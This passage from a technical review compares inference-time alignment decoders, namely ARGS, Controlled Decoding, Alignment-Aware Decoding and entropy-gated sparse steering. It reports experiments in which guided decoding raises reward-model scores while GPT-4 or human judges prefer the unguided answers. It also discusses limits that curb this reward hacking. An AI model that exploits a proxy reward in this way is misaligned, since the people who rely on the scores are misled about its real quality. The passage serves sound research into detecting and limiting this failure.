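The most direct evidence of exploitation comes from tests of ARGS on Qwen3 8B at guidance strengths from 0.5 to 2. As the strength rose, so did the reward, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unguided model's fell below 40%. Ties counted in the guided model's favour, so it lost more than 60% of the comparisons. Capping each token's reward at 5 or 2 lowered the reward score but improved GPT-4's ratings at the higher strengths. With the cap at 2, Wang and colleagues saw no reward hacking at any strength they tried.

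### Why Controlled Decoding failed on Llama 3

Controlled Decoding failed differently on Llama 3 8B Instruct, because the reward itself went down. Wang and colleagues sampled 10 answers from the model for each of 10,000 prompts, scored them with a Skywork reward model, and trained the prefix scorer on the results. As guidance strength rose, the average reward of the decoder's answers fell quickly, with noticeable drops even at small strengths. They then rescored the same answers with another reward model, UltraRM, and trained a new scorer. This one was more stable, but even at its best guidance strength, it raised the reward by only 0.06. Doubling the training data or trying other learning rates and network designs didn't help.

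Wang and colleagues blame the learned value function. They suggest that it fails to generalize because the model's answers to the training prompts differ too much from its answers to the test prompts. They point out that ARGS, which has no learned value function, did improve the same model.

The ARGS result rules out the explanation that Llama 3 8B Instruct had no room to improve on this reward, but several others remain. If the two reward models spread their scores differently, the same nominal strength would steer harder with one than with the other, which could explain some of the contrast between Skywork and UltraRM. It can't easily explain why a scorer would do harm at small strengths, since a decoder with a good scorer should improve before it gets worse.

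The training method is another possible cause. The scorer learned by bootstrapping, so errors may have built up along the answer. Like the PPO critics, it may also have learned which prompts tend to earn high rewards but not which tokens matter. The differences between candidates' scores would then be mostly noise, and more data of the same kind might not fix that. But the same method worked on Qwen3 8B, so neither fault is inevitable.

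To help separate these explanations, one could sample continuations from a few hundred candidate tokens and compare their average rewards with the scorer's predictions. If the predictions were accurate on training prompts but poor on test prompts, Wang and colleagues' account would be right. If they were poor on both, the training method or the network would be at fault. Final rewards alone are not enough to support their conclusion that Controlled Decoding has a fundamental limitation in this setting.

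### Maximizing the DPO ratio

DPO makes it possible to steer decoding without a trained scorer. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) also addresses inherited bias. Even a perfectly trained DPO model can give the worse of two answers a higher probability if the reference model favors it strongly enough. The method therefore ignores the reference model's preferences, which amounts to unlimited guidance strength, and chooses the token with the highest log(π_DPO(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), the implicit advantage divided by the KL weight.

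Without restrictions, the method typically produced degenerate text, for which Berdoz and colleagues give two reasons. Words that grammar requires are likely under both models, so their ratios are close to 1 and the decoder passes over them. Very rare tokens can have huge ratios after a tiny change in probability. Suppose a sentence is complete, and DPO has changed the probability of a full stop from 0.96 to 0.95 and that of an irrelevant token from 0.000001 to 0.00001. The ratios are 0.99 and 10, so the decoder picks the irrelevant token.

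Alignment-Aware Decoding first drops every token whose probability under the DPO model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. In the example, the cut-off is 0.095 and only the full stop remains. Fujimoto and colleagues had proposed the same kind of ratio test for offline Q-learning on Atari games, where it also restricted the training targets. Alignment-Aware Decoding applies the test only during decoding, and to the DPO model's own probabilities. So a token that DPO wrongly made likely passes the filter, and its inflated ratio then raises its score.

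Berdoz and colleagues tested four models on six preference data sets, training each DPO model on a tenth of the data. Their method earned the highest average reward in every case, beating greedy decoding, best-of-2, and proxy tuning applied to the reference model itself. They used an outside reward model and GPT-4 to judge the models trained on two of the data sets, Skywork and Nectar, on AlpacaEval prompts. The table gives the win rate against greedy decoding from the same DPO model.

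| Model | Skywork, reward model | Skywork, GPT-4 | Nectar, reward model | Nectar, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 72% | 76% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama 8B | 78% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 66% | 73% | 84% | 44% |
| Qwen3 4B | 74% | 75% | 85% | 54% |

The reward model and GPT-4 agree on the Skywork models but not on the Nectar ones. For Qwen3 0.6B, the decoder won 84% of comparisons according to the reward model but lost more than half according to GPT-4. Both the DPO model and the reward model were trained on Nectar data, so they may share biases from it. The probability filter was on throughout, so a decoder can score well with a reward model using only plausible tokens.

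Human raters preferred the method to greedy DPO 58.7% of the time and to best-of-2 73.5% of the time, in 502 judgments of answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Skywork. If the judgments were spread evenly over the four baselines, the standard error for the greedy DPO comparison would be more than 4 points, and the method's lead over an even split would be about two standard errors.

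Running two models for every token cuts the speed to roughly half that of greedy decoding, or about three quarters with two processors. A cut-off between 0.1 and 0.2 worked best. The gains were smaller when DPO had tuned all the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. In that case, proxy tuning did better on one of the six data sets for both models tested.

Beam search over the same ratios gave rapidly worse results as the number of beams grew, even with a strict cut-off of 0.7. Much the same had happened with beam search on a DPO model in the 2024 experiment. Beam search over the ratios became useful only after the researchers stopped applying the ratio wherever the model was nearly certain of the next token.

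Training on the decoder's output compounds its errors. Berdoz and colleagues used the decoder's answers as the preferred examples for new rounds of DPO. On UltraFeedback data, the average reward under their decoder fell from 1.33 after one round to −0.27 after the second, and the second model beat the original in only 36.7% of comparisons.

### Steering only where the model is unsure

The rule that made beam search work can also limit over-optimization on its own. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a value model only at positions where the language model's next-token entropy is above a threshold, and leaves the language model unguided elsewhere.

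This targets a weakness of dense steering. When a model is 99% sure of the next token, the other nine of its ten most likely candidates share at most 1% of the probability. Most of them don't fit the sentence, and the value model has seen few texts that contain them. Steering can gain little there, and it can spoil the text if the value model overrates one of these candidates.

Hu and colleagues also changed the value model's loss. They found that the usual loss flattened the values along an answer, as it had in PPO's critics. Their loss requires only that the predictions average to the final reward and, like Q-RM's loss, does not specify how the reward is divided among the tokens. The new loss gave better results than the usual one when every token was steered. On AlpacaEval, an independent reward model scored Qwen3 1.7B at 1.81 without guidance, 3.13 with the usual loss and 5.53 with the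 new one. ARGS reduced the score to −9.57.

They compared several ways to choose the positions, including random choice, the first tokens of the answer, and patterns in the network's attention. Choosing by entropy worked best overall. Steering the early tokens was competitive on safety prompts but did worse on general instructions.

Steering 20% to 80% of the tokens gave the best results for nearly every model, and steering more either didn't help or made the answers worse. The best entropy threshold was about 1.0 nats across models and tasks, close to the entropy of an even choice among three tokens (1.1 nats). When Hu and colleagues steered every token, raising the guidance strength sharply reduced the AlpacaEval scores of two Qwen3 models. With sparse steering, the models could benefit from higher strengths.

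Steering about 20% of the tokens usually matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation, though the decoder still has to keep a value model in memory. The reward models used to train the value model and to score the answers both come from the Skywork series, so they may share flaws, although a smaller check with GPT-4o gave similar relative results. The gate can't help when the language model is confidently wrong, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later in the text.

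### What each limit restricts

| Limit | What it restricts | Measured gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HedgeTune (Khalaf and colleagues) | Strength of selection | About 10% over best-of-n from 50 samples, with the top 5% misranked | True scores for a calibration set |
| Cap on token rewards (Wang and colleagues) | Size of each reward | Better GPT-4 ratings at strengths where uncapped ARGS fell below 40% | Lower reward scores, and no distinction among tokens above the cap |
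| Probability filter (Berdoz and colleagues) | Candidate tokens | Raters preferred it to greedy DPO 58.7% of the time | Two model runs per token |
| Entropy gate (Hu and colleagues) | Positions | Matches best-of-8 with about a quarter of the computation | A value model in memory |

The gains aren't comparable across rows because the tests used different models, judges and baselines. The filter and the gate overlap more than they appear to in the table. Whenever one token has a probability above 0.91, every other token falls below a tenth of it, so Alignment-Aware Decoding has only one candidate left and steering stops. The gate doesn't filter candidates where the model is uncertain, so a decoder that scores the ten most likely tokens could still pick a poor one there. Combining the two limits might therefore be worthwhile.

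The filter and the gate mainly protect against value errors on unlikely tokens. They do little about a reward flaw that the decoder can exploit with ordinary words, as with the Nectar models. Lower strength and a cap reduce both problems, but they also weaken the useful signal.

Each limit also has a setting that someone must choose using a judge. Khalaf and colleagues make this explicit by requiring true scores. The other three settings were chosen using reward models or GPT-4, and a judge that shares the value model's flaws will favour a setting that is too loose. ARGS is the extreme case, since its own reward score kept improving over the range in which GPT-4 increasingly preferred the unguided answers.
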